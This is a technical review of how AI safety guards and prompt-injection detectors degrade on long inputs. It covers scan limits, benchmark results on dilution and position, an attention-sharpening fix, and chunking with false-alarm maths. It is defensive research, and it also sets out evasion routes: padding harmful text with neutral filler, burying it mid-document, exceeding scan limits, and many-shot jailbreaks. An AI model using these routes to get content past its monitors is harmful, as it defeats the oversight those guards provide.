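Model Armor scans only the first 256 web addresses in a prompt or response, regardless of the number of tokens. Google Cloud describes no special code for exceeding this limit, so an application that handles long retrieved pages may have to count the links itself. The real-time mode for streaming text has no token limit, while the buffered streaming mode keeps the usual limits.

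Developers who use the built-in connection to Gemini get less information than those who call Model Armor directly. Promptfoo notes that the connection's responses don't include detailed results for each filter, so a developer would have to check the logs to find out whether the injection filter covered the whole prompt. Google Cloud describes situations in which the connection continues without screening, but over-long text is not among them.

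### Azure Prompt Shields returns an error

Microsoft's Prompt Shields, by contrast, returns an error when input exceeds its limit, according to Microsoft's developer guide. The 10,000-character limit on documents also applies to the user's prompt. That is about 2,500 tokens of English, roughly one twenty-sixth of Model Armor's current limit.

The guide dates from the service's preview period, but gateways still use the same limit. LiteLLM's *Azure Content Safety Guardrail* page gives it as 10,000 characters per request, and LiteLLM splits longer text between words and sends each piece separately. TrueFoundry packs text into requests of at most 9,500 characters. It leaves a margin because the gateway and Azure count characters differently, so a developer who split text at exactly 10,000 characters could still get errors.

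A small limit that returns an error is the safer design for an application whose developers never thought about length. The first test with a long document fails visibly, so somebody has to decide how to handle long inputs. Model Armor accepts far more text in one request, but an application that overlooks the code it returns for a skipped scan will appear to work. The disadvantage of an error is that developers may be tempted to ignore it, especially once it starts blocking customers' reports.

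### Limits that give no signal

Some limits produce neither an error nor a code. J C (2025), in *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*, reported one in another Microsoft service, which checks whether the sources support a model's answer. The documentation allowed 7,500 characters. The service gave the expected result at 750 characters and a wrong one at 751, but it returned an error only at 7,501. This is one user's report about a preview version, and the cause could have been a bug or a documentation mistake. If the report was accurate, a developer who relied on the error would have accepted wrong results at up to ten times the length the service could handle.

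A guard's limit can also come from its training. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes guards built on Qwen3.5 models and trained on inputs of at most 1,200 tokens. It leaves longer inputs to the deployer, who can truncate them, route them elsewhere or check them in overlapping windows. The underlying models can take in much more. Ronchetti used the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on inputs of up to about 6,500 tokens. If a deployer forgot to handle the length, the guard would probably return a normal verdict on a text several times longer than anything it had trained on.

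A classifier can also miss an attack in a text that fits within its limit. In *Long text is systematically not detected*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user gabrieleai complained that a detector missed prompt injections that followed ordinary encyclopaedia text. A maintainer replied that one reason was the limited context length of BERT models, the family of encoders to which the detector belonged. But the example in the complaint has fewer than 300 words, perhaps 400 tokens, and such encoders usually read 512 tokens, so truncation probably doesn't explain that miss.

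An operator can test for a hidden cut-off by putting neutral text before a few samples that the guard flags correctly. The operator lengthens the neutral text step by step past the documented limit and records the verdict, the code and any error each time. If detections stop abruptly at the same total length for every sample, the guard or its wrapper is probably cutting the text there. If detections fade instead, a larger limit may not help.

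## How detection falls as the input grows, and why

In a large-scale test, Chen and colleagues padded unsafe samples with more and more neutral text to see whether guards' detections would stop abruptly or decline gradually. The inputs ranged from about half a page to about 65 pages, and for most guards the detections declined gradually. To find the cause, they first changed the padding text and then examined the numbers the guards compute while processing the input.

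### Building the long inputs

The benchmark, SafetyNIAH (short for "Safety Needle-in-a-Haystack"), surrounds a short passage labelled safe or unsafe, the needle, with Wikipedia text, the haystack. Because the haystack adds nothing harmful, the right verdict on the whole input is the needle's label.

To keep the filler text neutral, the researchers cut 500,000 Wikipedia articles into pieces of at most 2,048 characters and ran several guards over every piece, once as a user's prompt and once as a model's response. They discarded a piece if any guard flagged it in either role. These guards came from the list the researchers then tested, so at least some of the tested guards had already classified the filler as safe. Real contracts and mailboxes contain harmless sentences that guards flag, so the benchmark probably understates how often guards raise false alarms.

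Each input is L words long, where L doubles from 256 up to 32,768, and the needle's position p is 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. If the needle has n words, (L − n) × p words come before it and the rest come after. For example, a 100-word needle at the 25% position of a 4,096-word input has 999 words before it and 2,997 after. Each input has two versions, one with random Wikipedia text around the needle and one with text on a subject close to the needle's.

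This produced 19,200 prompts and 11,200 responses, for a total of 30,400 inputs. Each length had 2,200 unsafe inputs and 1,600 safe ones.

### How far recall falls

The 15 rows of results cover 13 models because two versions of Qwen3Guard each count twice. The table has six of these rows and the average of all 15.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words | Change in safe recall, 256 to 32,768 words (points) |
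|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 0.1% | −26.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 14.5% | +6.1 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 9.1% | 7.3% | +6.0 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 33.5% | +10.5 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 50.3% | +10.6 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 83.7% | 81.3% | 68.9% | −1.2 |
| Average of 15 rows | 73.1% | 43.8% | 23.0% | +1.3 |

On average, the guards lost roughly 50 points of unsafe recall, 29 of them by the time the input reached 4,096 words. That is about 5,500 tokens, which fits in the context window of every model on the list, so most of the loss was not caused by inputs being too long to fit.

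The guards failed at different lengths. WildGuard lost nearly all its ability to detect unsafe inputs between 1,024 and 4,096 words, while Qwen3Guard in strict mode still caught 63% of them at 16,384 words and then dropped to 33.5%. An operator who tested Qwen3Guard only up to 4,096 words would have had no warning of that drop. Detection by NVIDIA's NemotronGuard V2 didn't decline steadily. It fell to 17% at 4,096 words and recovered to 25% at the longest length.

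Safe recall (the share of harmless inputs that a guard passes) hardly changed on average. Chen and colleagues report a drop of 1.3 points, but the rows in their table average to a rise of 1.3, so the sign appears to be a mistake. Safe recall rose in 11 of the 15 rows. A guard that drifts towards answering "safe" automatically passes more harmless inputs, so the rise doesn't show better judgment. At 256 words, the average guard flagged 73% of unsafe inputs and 13% of harmless ones. At 32,768 words, it flagged 23% and 12%, so a flag at that length is much weaker evidence that the input is unsafe.

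### Unreadable replies and overrun windows

WildGuard and NemotronGuard V3 are exceptions to the pattern because their safe recall fell by 27 and 32 points. At the longest length, 40% of WildGuard's replies and 36% of NemotronGuard V3's were not in the required format. The researchers counted every such reply as wrong, so it became a miss if the input was unsafe and a false alarm if it was harmless.

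Unreadable replies don't explain WildGuard's drop in detection, however. At the longest length, WildGuard flagged only 2 of the 2,200 unsafe inputs. Even if every unreadable reply had been to an unsafe input, about 700 unsafe inputs would still have received a readable verdict, and only 2 of those verdicts were correct.

Formatting errors might explain much of gpt-oss-safeguard's loss of recall. Its recall was still 78.6% at 16,384 words, and most of the loss came in the final doubling of input length, where 6.5% of its replies were unreadable. If all of those replies were to unsafe inputs, they would account for 11 of the 15 points it lost. They could account for far fewer, because the published rate combines safe and unsafe inputs. An operator could measure the effect by retrying the inputs that produced unreadable replies, which is worth doing anyway.

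Some guards also received inputs longer than their context windows. Chen and colleagues name the model underneath each guard but don't say which guards these were or what happened to the extra text. ShieldGemma was clearly one of them, since the Gemma 2 model underneath it has a window of 8,192 tokens. At 16,384 words and above, it labelled everything safe. But its detection rate had already fallen from 41% to 7% at 4,096 words, well within its window.

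### Where the unsafe passage is

In prompts, guards caught more needles at the very beginning or end than at the three positions in between. The gap was 6.7 points at 256 words and 30.9 points at 16,384 words. In responses, it grew from 0.1 to 17.9 points over the same range, but only needles at the beginning of long responses were clearly easier to catch. Guards missed those at the end about as often as those in the middle.

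Chen and colleagues think this comes from the fixed text that surrounds the content in a guard's prompt. A guard may learn to look for instructions at both ends of a user's message but for signs of danger mainly at the start of a reply. They didn't test this explanation. At 32,768 words, even the end of a prompt lost most of its advantage, and recall there dropped from 55.5% to 31.3%.

The size of the gap depends on the guard. At 8,192 and 16,384 words, it was between 38 and 44 points for NemotronReasoning, GuardReasoner and YuFeng-XGuard, three guards of 4 to 8 billion parameters. PolyGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard still performed well at these lengths, while WildGuard and ShieldGemma missed nearly all harmful text, wherever it appeared. An operator who tests a guard by putting a harmful sentence at the top of a document will therefore overestimate how well the guard detects harmful text, and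 should also test with the sentence in the middle.

The subject of the filler made a smaller difference. Recall was 1.7 to 4.5 points higher when the Wikipedia text was on a related subject than when it was random. Chen and colleagues suggest that related text keeps the guard model primed for the risk.

She et al. added five relevant retrieved passages to harmful requests, then replaced them with random ones. The random passages flipped fewer verdicts for Llama Guard 3 and both gpt-oss models, but more for Llama Guard 4 and slightly more for Llama Guard 2. A flip can go in either direction, so fewer flips don't necessarily mean better detection, but it seems unsafe to assume that related text generally helps.

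### Dilution or length?

Adding filler to an input lengthens it and makes the unsafe passage a smaller share of it. Chen and colleagues define this share as s = n / L, where n is the length of the unsafe passage and L is the length of the input. So a 100-word unsafe passage is 39% of a 256-word input and 0.3% of a 32,768-word one. Dilution is the drop in detection caused by the shrinking share.

To separate the effect of length from that of dilution, they built a second set of 8,800 inputs by repeating the unsafe needle until it filled the whole input. These inputs grow just as long, but contain no safe text to dilute the needle. If length alone made the guards fail, recall should fall as far on this set as on the first.

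| What fills the input | Unsafe recall, 256 words | Unsafe recall, 32,768 words | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One needle in Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | −50.9 |
| The needle repeated | 85.4% | 67.5% | −17.9 |

(The first row differs slightly from the average in the earlier table because it counts each of the 13 models once, with Qwen3Guard in strict mode.)

By this estimate, dilution accounts for about 33 of the 50.9 points, or nearly two-thirds, and length itself accounts for the other 17.9. Chen and colleagues suggest that the effect of length comes partly from context-window limits and partly from the model's difficulty handling positions further into a text than it is used to.

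Two-thirds is a rough estimate. Repeating the needle removes dilution, but it also puts a copy at every position, which removes any loss caused by the needle being in the middle. The estimate therefore counts some of the effect of position as dilution. A text that repeats one paragraph hundreds of times is also unlike a guard's normal input, and it is hard to say whether that makes the estimate too high or too low.

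When the needle made up at least half of a Wikipedia input, guards caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe responses. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. This fits the dilution account, but inputs with a small needle share are mostly long, so this comparison can't separate the effects of dilution and length without the control.

Another of their tests used many-shot jailbreaking, a known attack in which the prompt consists mostly of example dialogues with harmful content. The unsafe share stays high as the prompt grows, so there is little dilution, but average recall for six guards still fell from 93.3% at about 4,000 words to 39.4% at about 64,000. The formatting problem again explains some of this drop. On this test, 88% of YuFeng-XGuard's replies were unreadable because the guard had followed the pattern of the example dialogues instead of returning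 a verdict.

### Chat, code and Chinese text

Wikipedia is unusual filler because it is tidy, formal and almost never dangerous. To check that the result didn't depend on it, the researchers repeated the test with real conversations between users and chatbots, source code in several programming languages, and Chinese Wikipedia. They used 800 needles and the same six guards each time.

| Filler | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 2,048 words | 32,768 words | Change (points) |
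|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 68.7% | 44.0% | 27.3% | −41.3 |
| Source code | 83.7% | 66.0% | 49.0% | −34.7 |
| Chinese Wikipedia | 71.7% | 51.0% | 38.7% | −33.0 |

In the main test, detection by the same six guards fell from 78.6% to 28.8%, or about 50 points. Detection fell with every filler, but by less with the three new ones. With source code, the guards still caught about half of the unsafe samples at the longest length, perhaps because a harmful request in ordinary language stands out against code.

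The 800 needles are split evenly across eight lengths and two labels, so there are only about 50 unsafe ones at each length. The differences between fillers may therefore be partly chance, but the fall in detection as the input grows is too large to be chance.

### From attention to verdict

A guard built on a language model produces its verdict as it does any other text, by predicting the next token. It makes this prediction at the last token of the input, so detection depends on how much information from the unsafe passage reaches that token.

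Information moves between tokens through attention. For each token, the model calculates a score for every token it can draw on, according to how relevant that token seems. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and takes in information from the other tokens in proportion to these weights. The conversion is called softmax:

weight of token j = e^(score of j) / sum of e^(score) over all tokens

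Suppose one unsafe token has an attention score of 4 and every filler token has a score of 0. The unsafe token gets 35% of the attention when there are 100 filler tokens, 5% when there are 1,000 and 0.5% when there are 10,000. It is just as relevant in each case, but the total attention is fixed and each filler token takes a little of it.

Chen and colleagues summed the attention weights at the last token in six guards, with separate totals for the needle, the haystack and the fixed text of the guard's prompt. The guards were Llama Guard 3, NemotronGuard V2 and V3, PolyGuard, Qwen3Guard-Gen and YuFeng-XGuard.

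As inputs grew from 256 to 32,768 words, the total attention on the needle fell by a factor of 3.0 to 5.1, while the total on the haystack rose. Because the inputs became 128 times as long, the guards still gave the needle far more attention than its share of the input's length. When the needle filled the whole input, it received more attention at the longest length than at the shortest.

The next step is from attention to logits. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to each possible next token before it turns the scores into probabilities. For a guard, the useful quantity is the margin:

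margin = logit of "unsafe" − logit of "safe"

If the margin is positive, the guard answers "unsafe". For guards that answer yes or no, the researchers used those tokens instead. On unsafe samples, the average margin shrank in all six guards as the input grew, and in several, much of the distribution moved below zero. In the repeated-needle inputs, the margins mostly held steady or rose slightly.

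The guard's verdict changes only when the margin falls below zero. If the margin shrinks from 3 to 1, the guard still answers "unsafe", but at −0.5 it answers "safe". This may be why detection by Qwen3Guard and PolyGuard barely fell over several doublings of input length and then dropped quickly. Operators of open guards can monitor the margin, which should fall before the verdicts change.

To check whether attention, margin and recall move together, the researchers calculated all three for each of the six guards at each of the eight lengths, then removed the trend with length that all three share. The remaining correlations were 0.65 between attention and margin, 0.83 between margin and recall, and 0.56 between attention and recall, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. These are fairly strong for 48 points, but the points come from only six guards, so they aren't independent. The researchers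 call the result consistent with the chain rather than proof of it.

The chain also explains only why a diluted passage stops counting, not why guards lost 17.9 points without dilution. The repeated-needle margins hardly moved for the six guards in this analysis, so that loss probably has other causes or occurred mostly in the other seven models.

### Testing the explanation

Chen and colleagues changed the attention directly and measured the effect on recall for unsafe inputs of 8,192 words or more, because a correlation can't show that attention drives the verdict.

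In the first test, the researchers gave the guard the full input but blocked its attention to everything except the unsafe passage and the fixed text of the prompt. Recall rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. When they instead hid the unsafe passage and left an equal amount of randomly chosen surrounding text visible, recall fell to 24.0%. Attending to less text therefore helped only when the guard could still attend to the unsafe passage.

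The guards flagged 24.0% of inputs even when no unsafe text was visible to them. This suggests that some of the 47.8% they scored on full inputs did not come from detecting the needle either, so the true effect of hiding the haystack may be larger than 22 points. However, models don't normally run with attention blocked in this way, and the blocking may itself cause odd verdicts.

The second test concerned attention heads. Each layer of a model calculates attention several times in parallel, with different scores each time, and each calculation is called a head. Attention to the needle was concentrated in a few heads, with the top 5% accounting for 28% to 52% of it, depending on the guard.

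To pick out the heads that find unsafe text reliably, the researchers calculated a selectivity for each one:

selectivity = (attention on the needle / number of needle tokens) / (attention on the haystack / number of haystack tokens)

A selectivity of 1 means the head treats the needle like any other text, and a high selectivity means it singles the needle out. They ranked the heads by selectivity at each length, averaged the rankings over all eight lengths, and kept the top 5%. Most of these heads are 40% to 70% of the way through the network.

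They then multiplied the attention that these heads paid to the needle by 2, 4 or 8, and rescaled the weights so they still added up to 1. Recall rose by 1.5, 3.8 and 6.4 points, respectively. The same change to an equal number of randomly chosen heads lowered recall by 0.1 to 0.3 points. The selected heads clearly matter, but hiding the haystack raised recall by 22 points, so much of the effect must come from other mechanisms.

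Safety training seems to strengthen heads that could already find relevant text. The researchers compared each guard with the model its developers started from and found much the same heads in both, with a correlation of at least 0.74 between the two rankings in every pair. At the longest length, the top 5% of heads carried 8 to 20 points more of the attention to the needle in the guards than in the original models.

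### Attention-Head Sharpening

Multiplying the attention on the needle works only in an experiment, because it requires knowing where the needle is. Attention-Head Sharpening is the researchers' version for real use. It leaves the guard's weights as they are and changes one calculation in the selected heads. Normally, a head computes its weights as

softmax(q · k / √d)

where q is a list of numbers from the token that is reading, k is a list from the token it is reading about, and d is the length of the lists. Attention-Head Sharpening divides by one more number, τ, between 0 and 1:

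softmax(q · k / (τ √d))

Dividing the scores by a number below 1 widens the gaps between them. In the example with one unsafe token, setting τ to 0.5 doubles that token's score from 4 to 8 and leaves the filler at 0. The unsafe token's share of the attention then rises from 5% to 75% with 1,000 filler tokens, and from 0.5% to 23% with 10,000.

This works because dilution reduces the attention the needle gets but not its rank. The selected heads still score the needle above the filler at every length, and sharpening uses that difference in scores to increase the attention it gets. But a head in a real guard also gives high scores to some of the filler, and sharpening strengthens those too.

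Chen and colleagues tried the method on 1%, 5% and 10% of the heads, with four values of τ. A moderate setting (10% of heads, τ of 0.5) was best on average at every length from 512 words up. More extreme sharpening could worsen results on short inputs. They used 70% of the needles to choose a setting for each guard, length and type of text (prompt or response), then tested it on the rest and on four other sets of long inputs. If the guard first answers "unsafe", the system keeps that verdict. It runs the sharpened version only if the first answer is "safe" or unreadable.

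| Test set | Measure | Without sharpening | With sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyNIAH | F1 | 64.9 | 76.4 |
| Many-shot jailbreaks | recall | 73.6 | 79.8 |
| Harmful requests in long harmless text | recall | 65.0 | 75.2 |
| Lengthened responses from Qwen3Guard's test set | F1 | 51.8 | 71.4 |
| Lengthened responses from a reasoning-safety test set | F1 | 53.6 | 68.8 |

The average gain over the five sets is 12.6 points, but this is only a summary because it mixes recall with F1. The gain varied widely between guards. NemotronGuard V2 gained 28 points and V3 gained 27, while PolyGuard and Qwen3Guard, which were already good, gained less than 2.

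Sharpening only partly restores a guard's short-text performance. On SafetyNIAH inputs of 32,768 words, the best single setting raised the average F1 from 40.2 to 56.2. The average without sharpening was 82.7 at 256 words, so this setting recovered a little over a third of the loss.

False alarms rose from 16.9% to 21.9% on SafetyNIAH but fell on both sets of lengthened responses, from 26.3% to 20.4% and from 24.9% to 15.8%. The system keeps every "unsafe" verdict, so the second pass can't have lowered the rate by reversing those verdicts. It probably did so by replacing unreadable replies from the first pass, which count as false alarms on harmless text, with readable ones. If so, some of the 12.6 points come from repairing the format and not from finding more unsafe passages.

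With the second pass, the guard processes 1.5 to 1.8 times as many tokens. The method also needs access to the guard's internal calculations, so it works for guards with published weights but not for a service that an operator reaches over the internet. Splitting the input into pieces, the other remedy Chen and colleagues tested, doesn't need this access and gained more, 21.8 points on average.

### Evidence from other groups

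The paired control and the attention analysis come from one research group, and the long inputs are synthetic. Chen and colleagues say tests on naturally occurring long documents are still needed. The planted harmful text is unrelated to the text around it, whereas the harmful part of a real report is usually related to the rest. The group's comparison of related and random filler suggests that guards would detect related harmful text slightly better, but this can't replace tests on real documents.

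Work by She and colleagues on retrieved passages partly agrees with the LongGuard results. Their least stable guard on requests, Llama Guard 4, also did badly in LongGuard, dropping from 55.5% to 25.1% between 256 and 1,024 words. Their steadiest guards on requests were OpenAI's general-purpose gpt-oss models, and the steadiest in LongGuard was the related gpt-oss-safeguard. On answers, however, gpt-oss-20b changed its verdicts more often than any other guard. Going from one retrieved passage to ten dilutes a request by almost a factor of ten, yet it caused few additional verdict changes for most of their guards, so dilution may not reduce detection as smoothly at short lengths as the LongGuard averages suggest.

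For prompt injection, the best independent evidence comes from *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). It tested nine detectors on instructions hidden in academic papers, CVs, code changes and email threads. There were 100 synthetic documents of each kind, with lengths from thousands to tens of thousands of tokens.

Four of the nine detectors were useless because two flagged every document and two flagged none. The first Prompt Guard missed between 37% and 98% of the planted instructions, depending on the kind of document. Prompt Guard 2 missed at most 5% but flagged between 41% and 95% of the harmless documents. PIShield, which uses a language model's internal features, raised no false alarms but missed between 13% and 85% of the planted instructions. The same kinds of failure occurred on real documents.

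Like LongGuard, these results show that long documents are hard for detectors, but the detectors failed differently. In Chen and colleagues' tests, the guards mostly drifted towards "safe", whereas several of these detectors drifted towards "malicious". Wikipedia filler that other guards had already passed would hide the drift towards "malicious".

The study doesn't show how much of the detectors' failure is due to length, because all the documents they were tested on were long. The planted instructions were also written as messages from an authority, such as a conference's organisers, and a detector trained on phrases like "ignore previous instructions" might miss them in a short text as well. Liu and colleagues varied the length when they measured how often the attacks worked on the protected models, and found that adding harmless text affected the success rate. They name dilution and position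 as plausible causes but did not separate them.

In *AprielGuard*, Kasundra, Praharaj and colleagues (2025) compared their 8-billion-parameter guard, from the software company ServiceNow, with competing guards. They used public benchmarks, whose texts are mostly short, and logs of AI agents at work, which run up to 32,000 tokens.

| Guard | Unsafe recall, public benchmarks | Unsafe recall, agent logs |
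|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 68% | 23% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 67% | 21% |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 86% | 46% |
| AprielGuard 8B | 89% | 77% |

The guards rank roughly as LongGuard would predict, with gpt-oss-safeguard ahead of the Llama Guards. But agent logs differ from chat messages in content as well as length, because they contain tool calls, code and plans. Most of these guards were not trained on such material, while AprielGuard was. The comparison also comes from the company that makes the winning guard.

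The same paper comes closest to a counterexample. AprielGuard's training data includes sequences of up to 32,000 tokens, and its developers tested it on 282 inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, such as incident reports and long conversations, with harmful passages or planted instructions inserted at varying depths. It caught 96% of the unsafe content with a 1% false alarm rate, and 98% of the attacks with an 11% false alarm rate. By comparison, the average guard in LongGuard caught under a third of unsafe inputs at 16,384 words, or about 22,000 tokens.

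If that result holds up, much of the decline comes from training guards on short text and is not a fixed property of language models. It is hard to know whether it will, because the test is private and small, with only 79 inputs in the longest band. Kasundra and colleagues also built both the training data and the test data synthetically, so the test may resemble the training data. No other guard was tested on it. When AprielGuard wrote out its reasoning first, its recall on unsafe content dropped from 96% to 78%, so even this guard's performance depends on how it is run. The idea still looks promising, and LongGuard doesn't test it, because Chen and colleagues deliberately left retraining out of their study.

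Another way to avoid dilution is to have the classifier score a document in pieces. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026), a paper on planted instructions that wait for a trigger, describes a detector called DeFuse that scores short overlapping windows of the text and uses the highest score for the whole document. The paper tests it on emails of 20 to 2,000 words, with 500 harmless and 500 attacked documents at each length and the planted text always in the middle. Its AUROC barely changed, from 1.000 at 20 words to 0.998 at 2,000.

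Despite that near-perfect score, DeFuse flagged many long harmless documents when the threshold was low enough to catch every attack. The share of harmless documents flagged rose from 0.2% at 20 words to 29.6% at 2,000 words.

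## Splitting the input into chunks and combining the verdicts

DeFuse flagged harmless emails more often as they got longer because it checks a text in pieces and keeps the highest score. Any system that splits documents into chunks (pieces that a guard checks separately) and flags a document when one chunk looks bad has the same problem, since each extra chunk is another chance to misjudge a harmless document. Splitting does let the guard check every token, so nothing is lost to truncation, and a planted sentence makes up a larger share of a short chunk than of a long report.

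### The algorithm

The operator chooses a chunk length W and an overlap o, the number of tokens that neighbouring chunks share. Each chunk starts W − o tokens after the one before it. A text of L tokens that is longer than W gives

N = ceil((L − o) / (W − o))

chunks, where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number. The guard scores each chunk as if it were a complete input, and an aggregation rule turns the N scores into one verdict.

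Splitting a 100,000-token input for a 512-token encoder gives N = 196 chunks without overlap, and the last chunk has only 160 tokens. With an overlap of 256 tokens, N is 390, and the guard processes almost every token twice.

Overlapping the chunks can keep a passage from being split between them. Without overlap, a boundary cuts a randomly placed passage of m tokens with probability (m − 1) / W, or about 9.6% for a 50-token passage and 512-token chunks. One of the two chunks still contains at least half of the passage, so the guard may catch it. With an overlap of o tokens, every passage of up to o + 1 tokens appears whole in at least one chunk. An overlap of 49 tokens would be enough for the 50-token passage and would raise N only from 196 to 216.

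### What Meta recommends and what others have built

For prompts longer than Prompt Guard 2's 512-token limit, Meta recommends splitting the text into segments and scanning them in parallel to detect violations anywhere in the prompt. The advice doesn't cover whether the segments should overlap or what threshold to use when there are many.

*dragon.ai.inference.prompt_guard_utils.PromptGuard*, a documentation page for DragonHPC's Python toolkit, describes code that splits a text of any length into chunks, scores up to 16 at a time, and returns the highest chunk score as the score for the whole text.

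The *Prompt Guard* page from F5, a company that sells network equipment and software, describes a sliding window in more detail. F5's gateway splits the input into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, with 512 as the default. By default, neighbouring chunks overlap by half their length, so an attack at the edge of one chunk also falls within its neighbour. The operator can turn the overlap off or raise it to one token less than the chunk length, which moves the window forward one token at a time. F5 warns that too much overlap repeats work without necessarily improving detection. The default threshold is 0.5, although the page's sample configuration uses 0.95. The gateway can reject a flagged request or just tag it with the score. F5 labels the feature experimental and says not to use it in production. F5 doesn't document how the gateway combines the chunk scores.

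Many injection detectors come without instructions for splitting long inputs. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026; not the Liu who led LongPIBench) ran fifteen detectors as their model cards specify. Only four have cards that call for splitting. Three are versions of Prompt Guard, and the fourth is Sheltron, a small detector that reads 1,024 tokens at a time with an overlap of 256. For these four, Liu used the highest score from any chunk. The other eleven truncated long inputs.

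### Maximum, mean and top k

The maximum rule flags a document if any chunk scores above the threshold. The mean rule averages all the chunk scores. The top-k rule averages only the k highest.

Here is how they behave on three invented documents of 196 chunks each, where scores run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe):

| Document | Maximum | Mean | Mean of top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every chunk scores 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
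| One chunk scores 0.95, the rest 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.025 | 0.21 |
| Every chunk scores 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Taking the highest chunk score catches a single unsafe passage in a document of any length. At a threshold of 0.5, it misses a document that is mildly suspicious throughout, and it flags a harmless document if the guard wrongly rates one chunk as unsafe.

The guard scored the chunk containing the single harmful passage correctly, but averaging that score with 195 low ones brings back the dilution that splitting was supposed to remove. The mean works better when harm is spread through the whole text. Errors on individual chunks partly cancel out, so harmless documents get similar averages, and the operator can set a threshold far below 0.5.

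*SpecGuard* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors (hidden behaviours that a trigger activates in a model), describes the same trade-off for scores averaged over several queries. Against an attacker who mildly adapted to the detector, the AUROC was 0.819 for single queries, 0.986 for averages of 10 and 1.000 for averages of 20. But when triggered queries are rare, a very long average can make a real activation look like normal traffic. The paper recommends using a few window lengths at once. An operator could likewise combine a maximum with a mean.

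The top-k rule falls between the two. It is less likely to flag a document because of one misjudged chunk and still responds when several chunks look unsafe, but it needs a lower threshold to catch a single unsafe passage.

An operator has fewer ways to combine verdicts from a guard that writes "safe" or "unsafe" without a score. The operator can flag a document if any chunk is "unsafe", which works like taking the maximum score, or only if several chunks are. No rule can distinguish a harmless document with one wrongly flagged chunk from an unsafe document with one correctly flagged chunk, because both produce the same verdicts.

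### How false alarms add up

Suppose the guard flags a harmless chunk with probability p, and its errors on different chunks are independent. It passes one chunk with probability 1 − p and all N chunks with probability (1 − p)^N. Under the any-chunk rule, the probability of flagging a harmless document is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N

For small values of N × p, this is close to N × p, so doubling the length of a document roughly doubles its false-alarm rate. With 512-token chunks and no overlap:

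| Document length (tokens) | Chunks | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.0005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 10,000 | 20 | 18.2% | 2.0% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 196 | 86.1% | 17.8% | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,954 | almost 100% | 85.8% | 1.0% |

Meta reports Prompt Guard 2's detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%. At that threshold, the guard would flag six out of seven harmless documents of 100,000 tokens.

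The 0.1% column is realistic too. Liu ran the detectors on 7,504 harmless chunks of 80 to 220 words from software documentation, business emails and educational web pages. At its default threshold, the larger Prompt Guard 2 flagged 0.1% of them and the smaller one 0.3%. PIGuard, another open detector, flagged 9.4%. Even at 0.1%, by the formula, a detector would flag about one in six harmless documents of 196 such chunks.

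Requiring more than one flagged chunk reduces false alarms. With p at 1% and 196 chunks, the guard flags about two harmless chunks per document on average. If the rule requires at least three, the false-alarm rate drops from 86.1% to about 31%. However, an unsafe passage confined to one chunk now gets through unless the guard also flags at least two harmless chunks.

### Real chunks are not independent

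Chunks from one document usually share an author, a subject and a format. A manual on computer security may contain dozens of passages that resemble attacks, while a novel may contain none. False alarms then cluster in a few documents, so the guard flags fewer documents than the formula predicts.

If false alarms clustered completely, a guard with a 1% rate per chunk would flag every chunk in 1% of harmless documents and none in the rest, so its document rate would also be 1%. If no document had more than one false alarm, the document rate would be N × p, up to 100%. Independent false alarms give a rate between these two. Overlapping chunks tend to produce the same errors because they share text, so going from 196 to 390 chunks doesn't usually double the false alarms.

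Liu tested real detectors on AgentDojo, a benchmark of AI agents that use tools such as email and banking. Solving its 97 tasks produces 339 harmless tool outputs, about 3.5 per task. The any-chunk rule applies here to tool outputs instead of chunks, so a false alarm on any of them blocks the task.

| Detector | Harmless outputs flagged | Tasks blocked if errors were independent | Tasks actually blocked |
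|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v1 | 3.5% | 11.7% | 12.4% |
| Sheltron | 10.6% | 32.4% | 28.9% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 31.9% | 73.9% | 53.6% |

The third column applies the formula to 3.5 outputs per task. Variation in the number of outputs per task explains some of the difference between the last two columns, and clustering probably explains much of the rest. The formula is nearly exact for the detectors with low error rates.

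DeFuse follows the formula closely as well. It reads windows of 15 words that start every 5 words, so a 100-word email gives 18 windows. *Defusing Explosive Prompts* lists how often it flagged harmless emails at a fixed threshold of 0.5, and the formula, run backwards, gives the rate per window:

| Email length (words) | Windows | Harmless emails flagged | Implied rate per window |
|---|---|---|---|
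| 20 | 2 | 6.4% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 18 | 30.6% | 2.0% |
| 500 | 98 | 85.6% | 2.0% |
| 1,000 | 198 | 98.4% | 2.1% |

At 2,000 words, DeFuse flagged every harmless email. The false-positive rate per window barely changes for emails of 100 words or more, although neighbouring windows share two-thirds of their text. One likely reason is that the researchers cut these test emails from one large pool of joined messages, so a long email was much like several short ones in a row. In a real report by one author, false positives would probably cluster more.

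### Setting a threshold for the whole document

An operator can choose the false-alarm rate α that is acceptable per document and work back to the rate each chunk may have:

p = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/N)

For α = 0.1% and 196 chunks, p is about 0.0005%, or one false alarm in roughly 200,000 harmless chunks. Meta reports Prompt Guard 2's detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate, which is about 2,000 times higher. The stricter threshold will catch fewer attacks. The size of the drop depends on how well the guard separates attacks from harmless text, and it can't be calculated from the detection rate at 1% alone.

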